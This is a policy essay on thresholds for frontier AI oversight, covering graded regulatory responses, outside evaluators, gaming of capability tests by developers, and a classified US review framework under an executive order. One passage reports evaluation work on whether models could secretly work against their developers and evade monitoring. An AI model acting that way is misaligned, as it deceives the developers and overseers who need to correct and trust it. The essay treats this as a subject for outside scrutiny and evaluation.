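A single trigger with a single response treats a model just above the line the same as one far above it. The regulator in the invented case could instead use a scale based on both the estimated increase in risk and the quality of the estimate. The increases below are in percentage points a year, where the limit is 0.1, and they account for the safeguards in place at the time.

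| Estimated increase | Estimate reliable to within a factor of 2 | Estimate reliable to within a factor of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.02 | Routine checks | More testing |
| 0.02 to 0.05 | More testing | Outside evaluators |
| 0.05 to 0.1 | Outside evaluators | Review by the regulator before release |
| Above 0.1 | Pause until safeguards bring the estimate down | The same, and outsiders check the safeguards before work resumes |

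When an estimate is below the limit, the response depends on the top of its uncertainty range. If an estimate of 0.04 could be wrong by a factor of 2, the true figure is at most 0.08, which is still below the limit, so more testing is enough. If it could be wrong by a factor of 5, the true figure could be 0.2, which is above the limit, so someone other than the developer should examine the model. The invented model, which adds 0.08 points with its safeguards, would go to outside evaluators if the estimate is good and to the regulator if it is poor.

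The scale gives developers a reason to measure well, since a narrower range brings a lighter response. It also gives them a reason to claim more precision than they have, so the regulator would have to judge the range as well as the estimate. The regulator could blur the boundaries, as the NRC does with shading in Regulatory Guide 1.174. For now, though, many estimates would not fit in either column. Righetti's range for bioterrorism with AI ran from 0.15% to 13% a year, and with a range that wide, a regulator would have to grade its response by test results instead.

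Outside evaluators have recently gained more access. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research examines whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR studies alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce looks for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire analyses models during training.

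Critics say this falls well short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

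Narrow access may be enough for outsiders to check a number that a developer has already published, but it is much less useful for finding a danger that nobody listed. Finding such dangers is often the better reason to involve outsiders.

Some outside scrutiny should begin before any trigger is met, because an auditor needs months to learn how a company works. The six companies that signed the White House accord in September have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and aim to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Thresholds could then determine how closely the auditor examines a particular model.

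### When to relax

Scrutiny that never eases would eventually cover every model. But if it stopped as soon as a measurement fell below the trigger, random error would switch it on and off. The regulator in the 48-hour example might start outside testing at 12 hours and end it only after two results below 8 hours.

Newer models seldom score lower than older ones, so better safeguards or better evidence will more often be the reason to relax oversight. OpenAI eased its August pause on this basis. It continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, restarted its largest training run on 28 August once the new requirements were in place, and still held back some experimental runs. It tied each step to a condition, which is safer than tying it to a date.

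The limit should sometimes rise. If hospitals and banks have fixed most of the flaws that a model can find, its ability to find them adds less risk than it used to. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits that move as human capabilities and confidence in safety techniques grow. Confidence alone is a poor test, because a company with a product to sell may become confident quickly. The evidence for loosening a limit should be at least as strong as the evidence for tightening it.

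A government's review also needs a deadline. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), policy consultant De Mooy suggests a fixed maximum period, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a defined legal power and gives its reasons. This protects developers from a regulator that fails to decide. But the period must be long enough. Even with full access to Astra and its own specialists, OpenAI needed 25 days to settle the model's level, so a 30-day review would leave an outside agency little time to spare.

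### Staying under the line

Because developers can get around a compute threshold, De Mooy would pair it with tests of dangerous abilities and a way to detect significant changes after training.

Developers can game capability thresholds too. A company could give its testers too little time to draw out a model's abilities, or test the model just before the phase of training that improves it most. A regulator could choose some test dates at random and compare results across models. If ten models measure between 11 and 12 hours and none between 12 and 13, the developers are probably aiming to stay just under the threshold.

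The consequences of crossing a threshold matter as much as the measurement. Few companies would cheat to avoid three weeks of extra tests, but many might be tempted if crossing meant a six-month pause. This is another advantage of a graded response that starts with modest requirements.

Exemptions can also invite evasion. The American framework for reviewing models before release reportedly excludes open models, so a company could avoid review by publishing its model's weights, even though that is the one kind of release nobody can reverse.

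### Who should set it

Newman and colleagues argue that companies must not decide alone what is safe enough. They point out that food and drug makers don't have the final say on the safety of their own products. They want governments, universities and civil society to help set thresholds and monitor how close models come to them. They do not count industry bodies as independent, because these bodies get nearly all of their funding from the leading developers.

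Developers can fairly reply that they know their models best and that a broad committee would be slow. Dividing the work would resolve part of this disagreement. The limit is a judgement about how much danger the public should accept, so a legislature, or a regulator that answers to one, should set it. The trigger is calculated from the limit, so a technical body could update it every few months without reopening the political question. Developers could run most of the tests, and outsiders could check a sample.

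OpenAI accepts some of this. It says that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, and complains that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. A regulator could tell OpenAI whether they do, but it could also abuse its power, especially if it works in secret.

### Executive Order 14409 and the secret threshold

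On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order on advanced AI and security. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026), requires agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities and determine the point at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. A developer can ask whether a model under development is covered, and can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

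The White House declared the framework for these reviews complete on 3 August. The order classifies the tests and the threshold but not the framework, which officials chose to withhold, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) added that companies had seen the final document at a meeting but could not copy it, and were relying on memory. One source said the definition of a covered model amounted to the government telling developers "you know what I mean". The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), and no news of its publication had emerged by early December.

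The government had already restricted AI models without a framework. On 12 June it applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public use for nineteen days. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary and said that a jailbreak report from Amazon had apparently prompted it. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and waited until July for approval to release it widely.

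Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the scheme is voluntary in name only. That seems right about its effect, since any developer that saw Anthropic's models disappear has a strong reason to cooperate. The think tank concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether either restriction was justified. The think tank also warns that a president could hold up one company's model while approving a rival's, and it wants Congress to require disclosure and access to the courts.

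The case for keeping the tests and thresholds secret is reasonable. Once a test is public, developers can train on it, deliberately or not, and its results become much less useful, as OpenAI feared with ExploitBench. A detailed list of tests might also reveal to hostile states what the NSA knows about attacking computers. And developers who don't know where a threshold is can't aim to stay just below it.

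Most of these arguments support secret tests, and only the last supports a secret threshold. That argument is weak because the largest developers deal with the government repeatedly and will learn roughly where the threshold is. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that secrecy favours the big companies that have read the rules, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A secret threshold also prevents a developer from working out its own margin, such as a trigger at a quarter of the threshold, so the company has to keep asking and may learn the answer only after it has trained the model.

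De Mooy cites export controls as a precedent. For decades, the American government published technical limits, such as encryption key length, so that companies knew their obligations, but kept its assessment methods classified. For AI, she would have the government publish the kinds of ability that lead to review, the standard of evidence and how the NSA's director decides. It would also publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and their results. OpenAI already splits its standards from its tests in this way, publishing its definition of Critical but keeping its test built from 20 recent flaws internal.
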